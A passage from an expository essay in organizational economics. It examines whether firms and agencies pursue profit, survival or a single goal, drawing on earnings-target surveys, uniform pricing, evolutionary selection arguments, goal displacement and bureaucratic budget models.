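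Hitting the forecast can't be the whole explanation either. A company heading for $1.40 will miss it by 50 cents whatever it does, so it should feel free to take the project. Graham and colleagues expected the probability of taking the project to recover at $1.40, but it fell a little further, and only 12 percent of respondents were more willing to invest at $1.40 than at $1.80. Perhaps executives think every extra cent of shortfall does more harm, or a company in that much trouble becomes cautious about any new spending.

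Their other answers point the same way. About 80 percent would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet a target, and 55 percent would delay a project even at a small sacrifice in value. Fully 78 percent would give up value to make earnings smoother. Yet only 8 percent would alter an accounting assumption, which wastes nothing by itself. The survey took place soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and one executive explained that auditors can question a company's accounting policies but cannot easily challenge ordinary business decisions. (Executives may also find it easier to admit to cutting research than to adjusting the books.)

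Executives sacrifice value to hit earnings targets partly out of self-interest. More than three-quarters agreed that a manager's outside reputation helps explain the wish to hit targets, and one said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Only 40 percent pointed to bonuses. But most also believed that hitting the target was the lesser evil for the company. Investors assume that a sound company can always find another cent or two, so they take even a tiny miss as a sign of hidden problems, and the share price can fall sharply. Graham and colleagues allow that, given this reaction, the executives may be choosing as well as they can. In that case the loss comes from how companies and investors deal with each other, and no single manager could fix it by caring more about value.

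About one in ten of the people surveyed responded, and their answers to hypothetical questions may differ from what they would actually do. If anything, the answers may understate the practice, since people seldom exaggerate how willing they are to waste their employers' money. The survey provides less evidence about how much money is lost. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal claim in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* that companies destroy more value by striving for earnings targets than investors lost in the high-profile frauds of the time. That total could be large even if each company's share is modest, and the executives described their sacrifices as small or moderate.

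### What companies tell their shareholders

Large American companies now tell their shareholders that they have several goals. Rajan, Ramella and Zingales (2023), in *What Purpose Do Corporations Purport?*, used software to identify the goals in the annual shareholder letters of the 150 largest American companies from 1955 to 2020. They counted 13 recurring goals, from profit and market share to ethics and the environment. Only a third of the letters stated any goal in 1955, but by 2020 all of them did, and the average letter stated about seven. Most of this growth came from established companies adding goals, rather than from companies with different goals joining the top 150.

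In the early years, only 42 percent of the companies that stated goals included some version of profit maximization, and none mentioned maximizing shareholder value. By the late 1990s, nearly all mentioned profit in some form. Social and environmental goals spread later, from about 20 percent of companies in 1980 to 91 percent in 2020.

Companies' stated goals differ greatly from what they pay executives to achieve. Since 2008, when detailed data begin, about 96 percent of top executives' pay has depended on the share price and other financial measures. The share of companies that use some non-financial measure in setting pay rose from 30 to 45 percent by 2020, but these measures determine only a tiny part of the pay. Companies that announced environmental or social goals tended to start programs, such as measuring their environmental impact, but their environmental fines remained high. After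 the opioid scandal came to light, companies involved in it announced a range of responsible-sounding goals.

Rajan and colleagues conclude that large companies mostly serve shareholders and treat the interests of customers and employees as steps toward that end, with some opportunism. This seems a fair reading, with two caveats. First, pay that depends on the share price and earnings has the problem Graham and colleagues documented, so it does not show that executives pursue long-run value. Second, companies whose letters emphasized shareholder value did not reliably earn higher or lower returns over the next five to ten years, though their sales and assets grew more slowly. Struggling companies were more likely to adopt the goal, so any effect of adopting it is hard to isolate.

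### One price for every store

Retail prices allow a more direct measurement, because a researcher can estimate what a chain would have earned by pricing differently. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, even though customers and competitors vary widely. A profit-maximizing chain would set prices according to each store's price elasticity, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by one percent. If an item costs the chain *c* and the elasticity is a constant *e* greater than 1, the most profitable price is *c · e / (e − 1)*. An item that costs $1 should sell for $2 where the elasticity is 2 and for $1.50 where it is 3. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that elasticities differ substantially among a chain's stores, and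 that the median chain gives up $16 million in profit a year compared with optimal prices.

Part of this gap may be an error in the benchmark. Customers might resent finding the same jar of coffee cheaper across town, and local managers may not estimate demand well enough to set better prices. If so, charging one price is closer to optimal than it looks. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give weight to managerial inertia, which would be a real failure to maximize profit. Kim and Navarrete (2026), in *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?*, find that uniform pricing varies among products within the same food category, and that what shoppers effectively pay differs between cities partly because the available chains and products differ.

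### Are the losses small enough to ignore?

A defender of the standard theory can reply that these departures are all minor, so "roughly a profit maximizer" still describes a firm well. (Milton Friedman's better-known defense, that firms need only behave as if they maximized profit, relies on competition to drive out the firms that don't.) The pricing study offers some support for the reply. Prices barely vary within a chain, but average prices differ between chains broadly as profit maximization predicts, so assuming that every chain maximizes profit gives a roughly correct picture of which chains are expensive.

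Whether a loss is small depends partly on what it is compared with. Suppose a chain sells $2 billion of goods a year and makes $40 million in profit. A loss of $16 million is less than 1 percent of its sales but 40 percent of its profit, a share that shareholders would care a great deal about.

Another reason that a small loss does not imply nearly optimal behavior is that profit changes little near its maximum. Suppose the chain in the earlier example has one store of each kind and charges $1.67 in both, which is the best single price. Each store sells 100 units a week, and the chain earns $133. It would earn $138 by charging $2 in one store and $1.50 in the other. By charging a single price, the chain loses only 3.4 percent of the possible profit, even though that price is 17 percent too low in the first store and 11 percent too high in the second. Someone who assumed that the chain maximized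 profit would predict the wrong price for both stores.

Profit maximization does well at predicting a chain's average prices, which way a company will move when its costs rise, and probably most choices where the best option is far better than the rest. It does badly where several options earn similar profits, because a firm's habits and its managers' interests can then decide the outcome. Such choices are a great deal of what a firm does. To pass the prediction test, the objective would also have to include the chain's habit of uniform pricing, or the analysts' forecast.

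The losses from earnings targets are harder to dismiss as small because they depend on how long a rejected project would have lasted. A $10 million project that pays 16 percent for one year, when capital costs 12 percent, adds about $360,000 in present value. If it paid 16 percent forever, it would add $3.3 million. Graham and colleagues didn't specify a duration in their question, so the executives could have had either kind of project in mind.

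Both studies also concern decisions for which someone could work out a better alternative. Jensen and Meckling thought the most important part of the conflict between managers and owners was probably a manager's weaker incentive to search for profitable new ventures, which takes effort and means learning about unfamiliar technology. They suspected that lavish offices were a minor part. Nobody can estimate the profit on a venture that no one looked for, so if they were right, the largest departures from maximum profit are missing from the evidence.

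## Does competition force firms to become profit maximizers?

Retail chains that could earn millions more by changing their prices are still in business, and so are companies that put off good projects to hit an earnings forecast. Many economists have argued that competition should correct such behavior in the long run. If better-run rivals can undercut wasteful firms, the wasteful firms will shrink or fail, and the survivors will behave like profit maximizers even if nobody in them set out to maximize profit.

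### Survival without intention

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that "maximize profit" does not tell a manager what to do when the future is uncertain, because every decision has a range of possible results. If one plan has a higher average profit but could end in a large loss, and another is safe but earns less on average, a manager may prefer either, and neither plan is the profit maximum. Alchian therefore set motives aside and held that firms with positive profits survive and firms with losses disappear, whatever reasoning or luck produced the result.

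He imagined thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, although the travelers know nothing. If the stations move to another road, the traffic moves too, even though no traveler has changed course. The same reasoning applies to a rise in wages. Firms that already used less labor per machine would have lower costs than their competitors and survive more often, so the average firm would use less labor than before, even if every businessman truthfully reported that he had not adjusted his workforce.

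A firm can also last a century by luck, so long survival doesn't prove skill. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years (with heirs taking over) perhaps a dozen.

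Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, made a much stronger claim, that economists may assume firms act as if they maximized profit. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* quotes the key passage. Friedman accepted that the immediate cause of a firm's behavior could be "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot", but he argued that the assumption holds because firms whose behavior happens to match informed profit maximization prosper and expand, while others lose resources and need outside money to survive. He dismissed asking businessmen how they make decisions, comparing it to asking octogenarians for the secret of a long life. By that standard, the survey of finance executives about earnings targets counts for little, but data on what chains charge in their stores still count.

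Alchian made a weaker claim, that a firm only has to be better than its actual competitors, not as good as it could possibly be. A runner can win a race in which everyone loafs. The economist Stephen Enke went further in 1951, arguing that in industries with active competition, only firms that had come close to the optimum, by luck or skill, would earn enough to survive in the long run. But some firm has to find the optimum first. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, a survey of the later theory, point out that competition can only select among kinds of behavior that already exist.

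If Friedman were right, it would matter a great deal for whether organizations have one goal, because a firm can be a maximizer whatever the people in it want. A coalition whose members disagreed would count as a maximizer if it always ended up doing the most profitable thing.

### What the argument leaves out

Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in his Yale dissertation. In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), he analyzed it using simple formal models of an industry in which firms compete, grow and shrink. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), he recalled that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned.

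Competition can turn firms into profit maximizers only if they keep doing what made them succeed. A firm that hits on the right price by chance will grow, but if it also sets next year's price by chance, the industry just has a larger firm with a random price. Winter also objected to Alchian that other firms can't learn from a firm that doesn't know why it succeeded, and that weak competition puts little pressure on anyone. He thought firms do behave consistently, because of routines and skills their people have built up by repetition. But competition then selects among existing routines, which may not include the best one.

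The argument does work under some conditions. Winter and Richard Nelson analyzed a market with fixed prices, where all firms have access to the same technology and grow by reinvesting their earnings. Profit maximizers have the most to reinvest, so they eventually dominate.

Prices don't stay fixed when firms grow, however. If some glassworks use gas and others use electricity, and gas is cheap, the gas-fired works earn more and expand. Their demand then pushes up the price of gas until the electric works earn more. The most profitable way to run a firm can therefore depend on how many others run theirs the same way. Nelson and Winter noticed this problem, and Blume and Easley modeled it in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002). They found that if the economy settles down, only profit maximizers remain. But it may not settle down, and in the meantime inefficient firms can drive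 out efficient ones.

A profit maximizer may also be less likely to survive than a firm that cares less about profit. Blume and Easley describe a result by Dutta and Radner (1999) in which a firm maximizes the present value of the dividends it expects to pay its owners. Beyond some level of reserves, the owners would rather have the next dollar now than leave it in the firm. For example, a firm might have a one-in-five chance of losing $1 million each year and otherwise gain $1 million, with owners who let it keep at most $3 million. Three losses in a row would wipe out its reserves, and the first such run would come after about 155 years on average. A rival that never paid a dividend could build up enough money to survive almost anything, but investors would have little reason to own it. Dutta and Radner concluded that the rules that give a firm the best chance of surviving are not the ones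 that maximize its expected profit.

Investors might correct this by refusing to fund badly run firms. Blume and Easley show that whether this works depends on the investors. If they all judged firms correctly and markets were complete (so that people could trade against every possible risk), a firm that failed to maximize profits would never raise the money to start. If some investors misjudge firms, the survival of badly run firms depends on whether those investors go broke, and with incomplete markets they might not. For example, an overly optimistic investor can bid up the price of a risky asset so far that a more sensible investor decides to spend instead of save, and the sensible investor's share of the wealth then shrinks.

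In his later essay, Winter put most weight on a different problem. Textbook maximization assumes that a firm chooses from a known set of options, but in practice the options depend on what its people know how to do, which changes as they learn. Competition can reward a firm for doing something no one had considered, but it cannot push firms toward the best possible option if no one has found it. Jensen and Meckling's worry about profitable ventures that managers never look for is an example, since a firm is at no disadvantage if its rivals haven't looked either.

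### How much does a new firm inherit?

Even when competition favors one kind of firm, the size of the effect depends on heritability, meaning how closely new firms resemble the ones they descend from or copy. Suppose an industry starts with equal numbers of lean firms, which carry little slack, and slack firms. Each year 8 percent of the lean firms and 10 percent of the slack firms exit, and a new firm replaces each one.

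If half of all entrants are lean whatever the mix of incumbents, the lean share rises to about 55 percent in 25 years and settles near 56 percent. At that point, equal numbers of lean and other firms exit, because 8 percent of 55.6 equals 10 percent of 44.4. Equal numbers of each also enter, so the share stays there however long competition continues.

If entrants instead copy incumbents in proportion to their numbers, the lean share tends to 100 percent. The odds that a firm is lean start at one to one and double about every 35 years, so the industry is two-thirds lean after 35 years, four-fifths lean after 70, and about 89 percent lean after 105. (These figures treat exits as spread evenly over the year.)

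Partial copying has a much weaker effect than full copying. In the table, some entrants copy a randomly chosen incumbent, and each of the others is equally likely to be lean or slack.

| Share of entrants that copy an incumbent | Share of lean firms in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| Half | 61% |
| Nine in ten | 83% |
| All | 100% |

Price's equation, which the biologist George Price devised for populations of living things, shows why. It splits the change in the average of any trait into two parts:

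*change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)*

Here *z* is the trait, and *w* is relative fitness, the number of successors an individual leaves divided by the average number. A firm that survives counts as its own successor. The covariance measures the extent to which individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The last term, for transmission, is the average difference in the trait between successors and the individuals they came from, weighted by fitness. It is zero if copying is perfect.

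In the example, *z* is 1 for a lean firm and 0 for a slack one, so its average is the lean share. When the shares are equal, the covariance is ½ × ½ × 0.02 per year, which adds half a percentage point to the lean share annually. If half of all entrants are lean whatever the current lean share, the transmission term starts at zero and becomes more negative as the lean share rises. At a lean share of 56 percent, new firms replace about 9 percent of the industry each year, and the lean share among them is 5.6 points lower than among the other firms. This lowers the industry's lean share by half a point a year, canceling the covariance term.

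*No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses the equation to argue that corporations hardly evolve at all. They compete, some die, and a few spin off new companies. But much of a company's character comes from its leaders, and a spin-off cannot copy them. If a company's descendants barely resemble it after four generations, the effects of selection can accumulate for only about that long. By contrast, DNA copying makes around one error per hundred million letters in each generation, so a gene with a 3 percent advantage has time to spread through a population over 768 generations, and other genes can then build on it.

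Yudkowsky accepted that bankruptcy removes incompetent companies and so makes the remaining ones look better. He compared this to the night sky, where we are less likely to see stars that exploded soon after they formed. Long-lived stars don't pass on their longevity, and nobody expects stars to have evolved intricate parts that make them last. In his view, companies have complicated features because people design them, and the removal of bankrupt companies adds little to that explanation.

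### Copying without offspring

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay replied that companies don't need offspring, because other companies can copy a successful idea directly. Alchian's theory had already treated imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity, and innovation as the counterpart of mutation. Managers who can't work out the best policy copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary markup or a standard advertising budget, and sometimes they copy badly and find something better by accident.

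Imitation can raise the share of lean firms considerably. In the example, if entrants are still lean only half the time but one slack firm in twenty also turns lean each year by copying a competitor, the lean share settles at 71 percent instead of 56. Practices can then spread without firms going bankrupt.

Denise Dollimore answers critics who doubt that Darwinian ideas apply to organizations by using a distinction from the philosophy of biology between what gets copied and what competes. On this view, a company can take part in evolution without reproducing, as long as one specifies how its knowledge passes to others. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay cited Eric Beinhocker's proposal that competition selects business plans, broadly understood.

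I think the imitation reply is correct as far as it goes, but copying has to be faithful and aimed at the right thing.

 

Much of what makes a company good at its work is skill that its employees use but cannot describe, as Winter emphasized, so competitors cannot copy it. Even written practices spread slowly. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that few American manufacturers adopted statistical quality control between the 1930s and the mid-1980s, although its advocates promoted it throughout.

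Copying the most successful firms can also spread practices that did not cause their success. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's results depend partly on skill and partly on luck. If luck tends to persist and is occasionally extreme, the best results come increasingly from luck over time, and selection can work against the most skilled firms. Managers who copied the leaders of such an industry would be copying whatever habits the lucky firms happened to have. Retail chains may have come to charge one price in every store through this kind of imitation, in which case copying has preserved a practice that costs them money.

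Yudkowsky's argument concerns complex features that take many rounds of selection to build. Another of his commenters pointed out that a single round can matter if the feature is simple. The commenter's example was self-replicating machines with a built-in shutoff, where one machine whose copies lack a working shutoff is enough to start runaway growth.

Leanness could be nearly this simple, since a firm can become leaner just by doing without something. If a severe recession removed 40 percent of the slack firms in the example and 10 percent of the lean ones, the lean share would jump from 50 to 60 percent in a year, higher than ordinary competition with unselected entrants could ever push it. But with half of all new entrants slack, the share would then drift back toward 56 percent, losing half of its excess over that level in about eight years.

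### Less waste or one goal?

Competitive pressure could reduce waste, so that a firm gets more of whatever it pursues from the same money. It could also unify the firm's goals, so that every department trades one goal off against another at the same rate.

A bus company might spend $900 on maintenance for each hour of delay it prevents, but only $300 for each hour it prevents through better scheduling. Moving $900 from maintenance to scheduling would add one hour of delay from breakdowns and prevent three. If a new competitor then pushes the company to do both jobs a fifth more cheaply, the costs fall to $720 and $240 an hour. The company is more efficient, but it still spends three times as much to prevent an hour of delay through maintenance as through scheduling. If competition had unified its goals, the two costs would have moved closer to each other.

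If firms become more productive or cut costs after competition intensifies, that is evidence that they waste less, but only weak evidence that they pursue a single goal. This holds even for the cleanest studies, which use a shock the firms did not cause, such as a new takeover law or the arrival of foreign producers. To detect a shift toward a single goal, a researcher would also have to compare the trade-offs that departments made before and after the shock.

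There is reasonable evidence that competition reduces waste, or at least improves performance. The organizational researcher William Barnett studied what he calls Red Queen competition, in which rivalry makes firms learn, which makes them tougher rivals and forces the others to learn in turn. According to *Evolutionary Logics*, he found that exposure to competition improves an organization's performance, but that the lessons can backfire when conditions change. This suggests that the firms had learned to cope with particular rivals rather than to pursue profit in general.

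Large firms may feel less of this pressure. In earlier work, Barnett argued that size brings institutional advantages that protect an organization from failure even if it competes poorly, while a small one must compete well to survive. As he predicted, the large survivors he studied were weaker competitors. Carroll and Harrison simulated competition among organizations using estimates from real industries. They found that these populations take a very long time to settle, and that a weaker strategy can persist if it becomes established early. The biggest and oldest firms are therefore poor evidence of what selection eventually produces.

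There is much less evidence that pressure unifies firms' goals. Airlines in financial trouble put safety ahead of other goals, and struggling companies were more likely to tell their shareholders that they aimed to maximize shareholder value. But neither a ranking of goals in a crisis nor a statement to shareholders establishes how much of one goal a firm would give up for another. Retail chains have kept uniform prices across their stores despite competing with one another.

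Friedman discussed a case in which rivalry strengthened a goal other than immediate profit. During the Second World War, the American government capped cigarette prices while manufacturers' costs were rising. Perfectly competitive firms would have produced less. The cigarette companies largely respected the cap and produced substantially more, which Friedman attributed to each firm's desire to keep its market share and the prestige of its brand. Because of a special tax on high profits, the government in effect bore much of the cost. The companies may have wanted market share for the sake of profit after the war, so they could still have been maximizing profit over a longer period. But anyone predicting their output from current profit would have expected it to fall.

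There is reason to expect competitive pressure to cut waste more readily than it unifies a firm's goals. A manager can cancel a contract or close a spare line without changing anything else, and the savings appear at once. Putting one price on delay across a company means changing budgets, job descriptions and bonuses that people have already negotiated, and a partial change may leave the company worse off than before. Alchian compared trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can crawl to the top of the rock it is on but might first have to go down to reach the top of the mound.

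Intense competition could still make a divided firm act like a unified one. Alchian's requirement of positive profit is a minimum, much like one of Cyert and March's aspiration levels, and a firm can spend whatever it earns above that minimum on its members' other aims. If investors require a return of 10 percent and the firm could earn 14, it can spend the other four points on steady employment, a wide product range or a handsome headquarters. As rivals improve and prices fall, the best return it could earn might drop to 10 percent. The firm would then have to choose the most profitable option every time or go under, so it would pass any test of profit maximization even though its members' aims had not changed.

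As with the cuts a firm makes in a bad year, the difference would show only when the pressure eased, for instance if a tariff shut out foreign rivals.

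## Do organizations drift toward survival and growth as their real goals?

Political parties, charities and government agencies have no profit to maximize, but they need members, donations or a budget to keep going. Sociologists have long argued that this need can crowd out an organization's other goals. Goal displacement occurs when an organization's rules, measures or own survival replace its stated purpose. If it always ended in survival and growth, organizations that began with different purposes would come to pursue the same goal, and each would have something close to a single goal.

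### The leaders' party

The sociologist Robert Michels belonged to the German Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907 and made it the main case in his *Political Parties* (1911). The party was the world's first socialist party with a million members, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). Members could not run a party of that size in their spare time, so it needed full-time officials. Members were supposed to control these officials through delegate conferences, but they lacked the officials' experience and time.

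Workers who became professional politicians also gained income and status, and usually stopped being working class. They could have lost all this in a failed uprising. The encyclopedia entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of* summarizes Michels as arguing that, for the party's small elite, the organization became an end in itself instead of a means to revolution. Michels thought every large organization would go the same way, and he called this the iron law of oligarchy.

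His law combines two claims: that a minority will rule, and that it will put its own position ahead of the organization's purpose. The first has held up better. Sills's *Voluntary Associations* reviews the later research, including Seymour Martin Lipset's study of a labor union that its members did control. Lipset concluded that most unions cannot sustain democracy most of the time. But he also thought that even a dictatorial union protects its members' wages better than no union, unless the state or the employer controls it. So union leaders can hold on to office and still do much of what the union is for.

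Reinhard Bendix, another critic Sills discusses, argued that a ruling clique can impose its own idea of success only while the members disagree about what success means. If he was right, leaders can substitute their own aims for the organization's because its members already want different things. A party whose members all wanted the same revolution on the same date would be much harder to divert from that goal.

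### Rules and allies

Robert Merton, also a sociologist, described a form of displacement that can happen without self-interested leaders. To make its staff reliable, an organization trains and rewards them for following rules, and they come to value the rules for their own sake. One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew the explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. American officials denied Balchen citizenship because Byrd's expedition had interrupted the continuous residence that the law required.

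It's hard to see how this decision helped the officials' department to survive or grow. The same is true of the informal groups that form among workers, which Sills lists as another source of goal displacement. Researchers who studied Western Electric's Hawthorne Works in Chicago from 1927 to 1932 found groups that kept output below what managers wanted. In both cases, local goals such as correct procedure and an easier day replaced the official one.

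Philip Selznick's study of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), fits the survival story better. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted the TVA, a federal agency, to develop a whole river valley through flood control, cheap fertilizer, reforestation and small rural industries as well as electric power (*Crisis Behind The TVA*, Invention & Technology). An agency with such a broad remit could make many enemies. The TVA handed part of its agricultural program to local organizations, which gained a say in its policy. Selznick called this co-optation and concluded that it turned the TVA away from some of its major goals.

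The TVA thus gained local support by taking on some of its supporters' aims, much as a manager in Cyert and March's firm wins allies by promising them policies. It survived and became the largest electric utility in the United States. *Power Plays*, a later history that re-examines Selznick's work, puts more weight on New Deal conflicts and "ruthless domination", according to its publisher, SUNY Press. On either account, the TVA's farm policy depended on which outside groups it needed, so an observer who knew only that the agency wanted to survive could not have worked out that policy.

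### When the goal is met

Achieving its goal can threaten an organization's survival. Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. The foundation, which adopted the name March of Dimes in 1979, says it concentrated on vaccine research for its first 17 years. On April 12, 1955, its head, Basil O'Connor, announced that the Salk vaccine worked. The foundation had volunteers and a famous fund-raising campaign, but it would soon have no disease to fight.

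The foundation could have closed, but O'Connor told reporters that it was considering taking up mental health, which he called the greatest single problem facing Americans. It eventually chose arthritis and birth defects. An acquaintance who had urged him to choose mental health did not know why he changed his mind, according to an interview for an oral history at Columbia University.

Sills had studied the foundation's volunteers for a 1957 book, and he called the adoption of new goals goal succession. He compared four other associations that had to adapt when conditions changed:

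| Association | Original goal | What changed | Goals it added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's Christian Temperance Union | Encourage abstinence from alcohol | The middle class came to accept drinking | Express moral indignation; censure the new middle class | Same size, but with poorer members and in retreat |
| Townsend Organization | National pensions for the aged, to relieve the Depression | The Depression ended and private pensions spread | Recreation for the aged; retail sales to fund itself | Sharp fall in membership |
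| Young Men's Christian Association | Improve young men's spiritual, mental and social condition | Society became more secular | More athletics and social activities, less evangelism | Broader membership, including women and non-Protestants |
| American National Red Cross | Relieve suffering in wars and disasters | The world wars ended; government took on more disaster relief | Public health work; a blood donor program | Greater size and influence |

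The Townsend Organization came closest to making survival its purpose, since it sold goods simply to keep itself going, and it did badly. The Red Cross grew by finding useful work that others wanted done. But Townsend's decline may have led it to sell goods, rather than the other way around, because a dying association has more need to sell things. Four cases can't settle the question, but they suggest that openly pursuing survival is a poor way to survive for an organization that depends on volunteers, who give their time to a cause.

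Some organizations also dissolve once they achieve their purposes. Sills mentions the Sons of Liberty and the Committees of Correspondence, which did so after the American Revolution. Such cases are easy to overlook because the organizations are no longer there for sociologists to observe.

### Paid by the measure

An organization can also lose sight of its purpose because it rewards something else. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr 1995, an update of his 1975 article) describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. It measured accuracy by counting returned checks and letters of complaint, but patients rarely complained about overpayments, only about underpayments. The company also measured payment delays, which writing to doctors for clarification would have increased. New staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

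The company's annual raises made this worse. Outstanding workers received 5 percent, nearly everyone else 4 percent, and those guilty of gross negligence 3 percent. Anyone absent or late three times in six months lost the whole raise. A typical worker earning $20,000 would therefore gain $200 a year for outstanding work and lose $200 for gross negligence, but lose $800 for a third late arrival. Kerr observes that the company hoped for performance but paid for attendance, and got attendance as a result.

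He also describes Broward County, Florida, where three court-appointed experts examined anyone whose competence was in question. A psychiatrist earned $325 for finding the person incapacitated and $125 for finding them competent. Court-appointed lawyers earned $325 if their clients lost and $175 if their clients won. Of the 598 cases begun and finished there in 1993, 570 (about 95 percent) ended in a finding of incapacity. The fees may have influenced these findings, but families may also seldom start such proceedings unless the person is plainly unwell. A better test would compare Broward with a county that paid the same fee for either verdict.

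Tony Blair's government in Britain tried something similar on a national scale. From 2001 to 2005, it gave English hospital trusts and other health service bodies annual ratings of zero to three stars, which depended heavily on a small number of key targets (Bevan and Hood 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*). Bevan and Hood's longer paper, *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), calls the system "targets with an element of terror". According to the paper, the system assumes that the part of the service officials measure can stand for the whole, and that measurement errors and gaming, meaning efforts to hit a target in ways that defeat its purpose, do not matter much.

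Hood (2006), in *Gaming in targetworld*, drew on documents and interviews with senior officials, and found the three classic types of gaming that economists knew from Soviet planning. A hypothetical hospital can illustrate them:

- **Ratchet effects.** The government sets next year's target a little above this year's result. The hospital could treat 1,100 patients this year but treats 1,020, so that next year's target will be easy.
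- **Threshold effects.** The target is to treat emergency patients within four hours. Staff hurry to see a patient who has waited three hours and fifty minutes, while a sicker one who has already waited five hours no longer affects the score.
- **Output distortion.** Waiting times improve because the hospital moves nurses from a ward whose results nobody counts, or because someone changes the records.

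Hospitals reported successes, and some of the improvement may have been real. But the gaming is evidence that staff had not come to value short waits for their own sake, since staff who did would have had no reason to alter records. The target was more like a condition they had to meet while pursuing other aims, and it influenced them only because ministers enforced it.

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, doubt that it is always foolish to reward one thing while hoping for another. Organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals. A police department, for example, may need its officers to do a good deal of social work, and a chief who rewarded only arrests but constantly praised patience might get some of each. On this view, mixed signals are one way for a coalition to keep pursuing all its goals, and a single consistent reward could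 do more harm by letting one goal displace the others. This seems right for the police but less plausible for the insurance company, because overpaying surgeons was probably not one of its goals.

### Does every agency want a bigger budget?

The economist William Niskanen gave a precise version of the claim that organizations pursue growth. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), he assumed that the head of a government bureau wants the largest possible budget, because pay, prestige and influence tend to rise with it. Kerr provides some support for this assumption. He lists adding staff and budget among the things that companies reward managers for even while they hope for leaner organizations, and he notes that governments often base an agency's next budget on what it spent this year.

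In Niskanen's model, the bureau is the only supplier of some service, and the legislature doesn't know what the service costs to produce. The bureau makes a single offer of a set amount of output for a set budget, which the legislature can accept or reject. Suppose that *Q* units of a service are worth *100Q − Q²* thousand dollars to the legislature, and each unit costs $60,000. The best amount is 20 units, because each further unit is worth less than it costs. The 20 units are worth $1.6 million and cost $1.2 million, a gain of $400,000.

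The bureau instead offers 40 units for $2.4 million. Those units are worth exactly $2.4 million, so the legislature is no worse off than if it bought nothing, and it accepts. The bureau is twice the best size, and its last unit costs $60,000 but is worth about $20,000. It needs the full $2.4 million to produce the 40 units, so the whole loss comes from producing too much, not from wasteful production.

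Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger objected early on that officials would rather have a surplus to spend as they like than money they must spend on producing services. To get the largest surplus, the bureau should offer 20 units for $1.6 million, spend $1.2 million on producing them, and use the other $400,000 for extra staff, comfortable offices or pet projects. It would then be the right size but wasteful, the reverse of Niskanen's prediction. Niskanen later accepted that it was better to assume officials maximize the discretionary part of the budget. This change matters for whether a bureau has a single goal, because a surplus is only a means and officials may disagree about how to spend it. If they do, the bureau has the same conflicts as a company with organizational slack.

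Other critics object that legislatures can find out what a bureau's work costs. A committee can ask for the cost of 20 units, hire auditors, or compare the bureau with a similar one elsewhere. If it learned that a unit costs $60,000, it could order 20 and pay no more than $1.2 million. The bureau's growth then depends on how well informed the legislature is, as well as on what the bureau wants.

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy questioned whether officials want growth. Much of a large budget passes through an agency to contractors or benefit recipients, and managing it is dull. He argued that senior officials prefer interesting policy work in small offices close to power, and may be glad to hand routine programs to someone else. A budget maximizer would resist losing a large program, so a department that gave one away voluntarily would be evidence for Dunleavy's view.

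### How often do agencies close?

If agencies made survival their goal and were good at pursuing it, few should end. The two best-known studies of American agencies seem to disagree about how often agencies end. Herbert Kaufman found that the great majority of federal agencies that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973. David Lewis found that more than half of the agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended.

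Both can be right, because Kaufman started with agencies that had already lasted until 1923 and missed any that the government created and closed in the next fifty years. Suppose a government creates ten agencies a year, of which six close after five years and four are permanent. After fifty years it has 200 permanent agencies and 30 temporary ones. A researcher who lists these 230 and returns fifty years later will find 200 of them, a survival rate of 87 percent. But 270 of the 500 agencies created in between, or 54 percent, will have closed.

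The two lists also covered different kinds of agencies. Kaufman looked mainly inside the executive departments, while Lewis included independent agencies, which lack a department's protection. Researchers can also disagree about whether an agency has ended. If a president merges an office into a larger one, its staff may carry on the same work under another name, so a researcher who tracks names may count the office as ended while one who tracks the work will not.

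Neither result measures how much an agency wants to survive, since Congress and the president usually decide whether it does. Lewis found that agencies were more likely to be closed after political turnover, which suggests that they depend heavily on allies in office. An agency can last for a century because farmers or veterans insist on it, even if its staff are indifferent, and it can close within a year however desperately its staff want to save it.

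Organizations generally do not seem to be good at surviving. *Organizations as Action Generators* (Starbuck, 1983) claims that nearly all of them disappear within a few years. Starbuck thinks they mostly act without reflection and change in small steps that make sense to top managers, so they change too little and in the wrong ways. An organization could want to survive and still be bad at it, but if survival were the one goal behind all its choices, its managers would presumably be quicker to drop habits that threatened it.

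### One new goal or several?

An organization may try to survive because its members have stopped caring about anything else, or because they want different things that all require it to exist. In the second case, members who disagree about its goals can still agree to protect its budget, so the organization will defend itself consistently even though it has no other settled aim.

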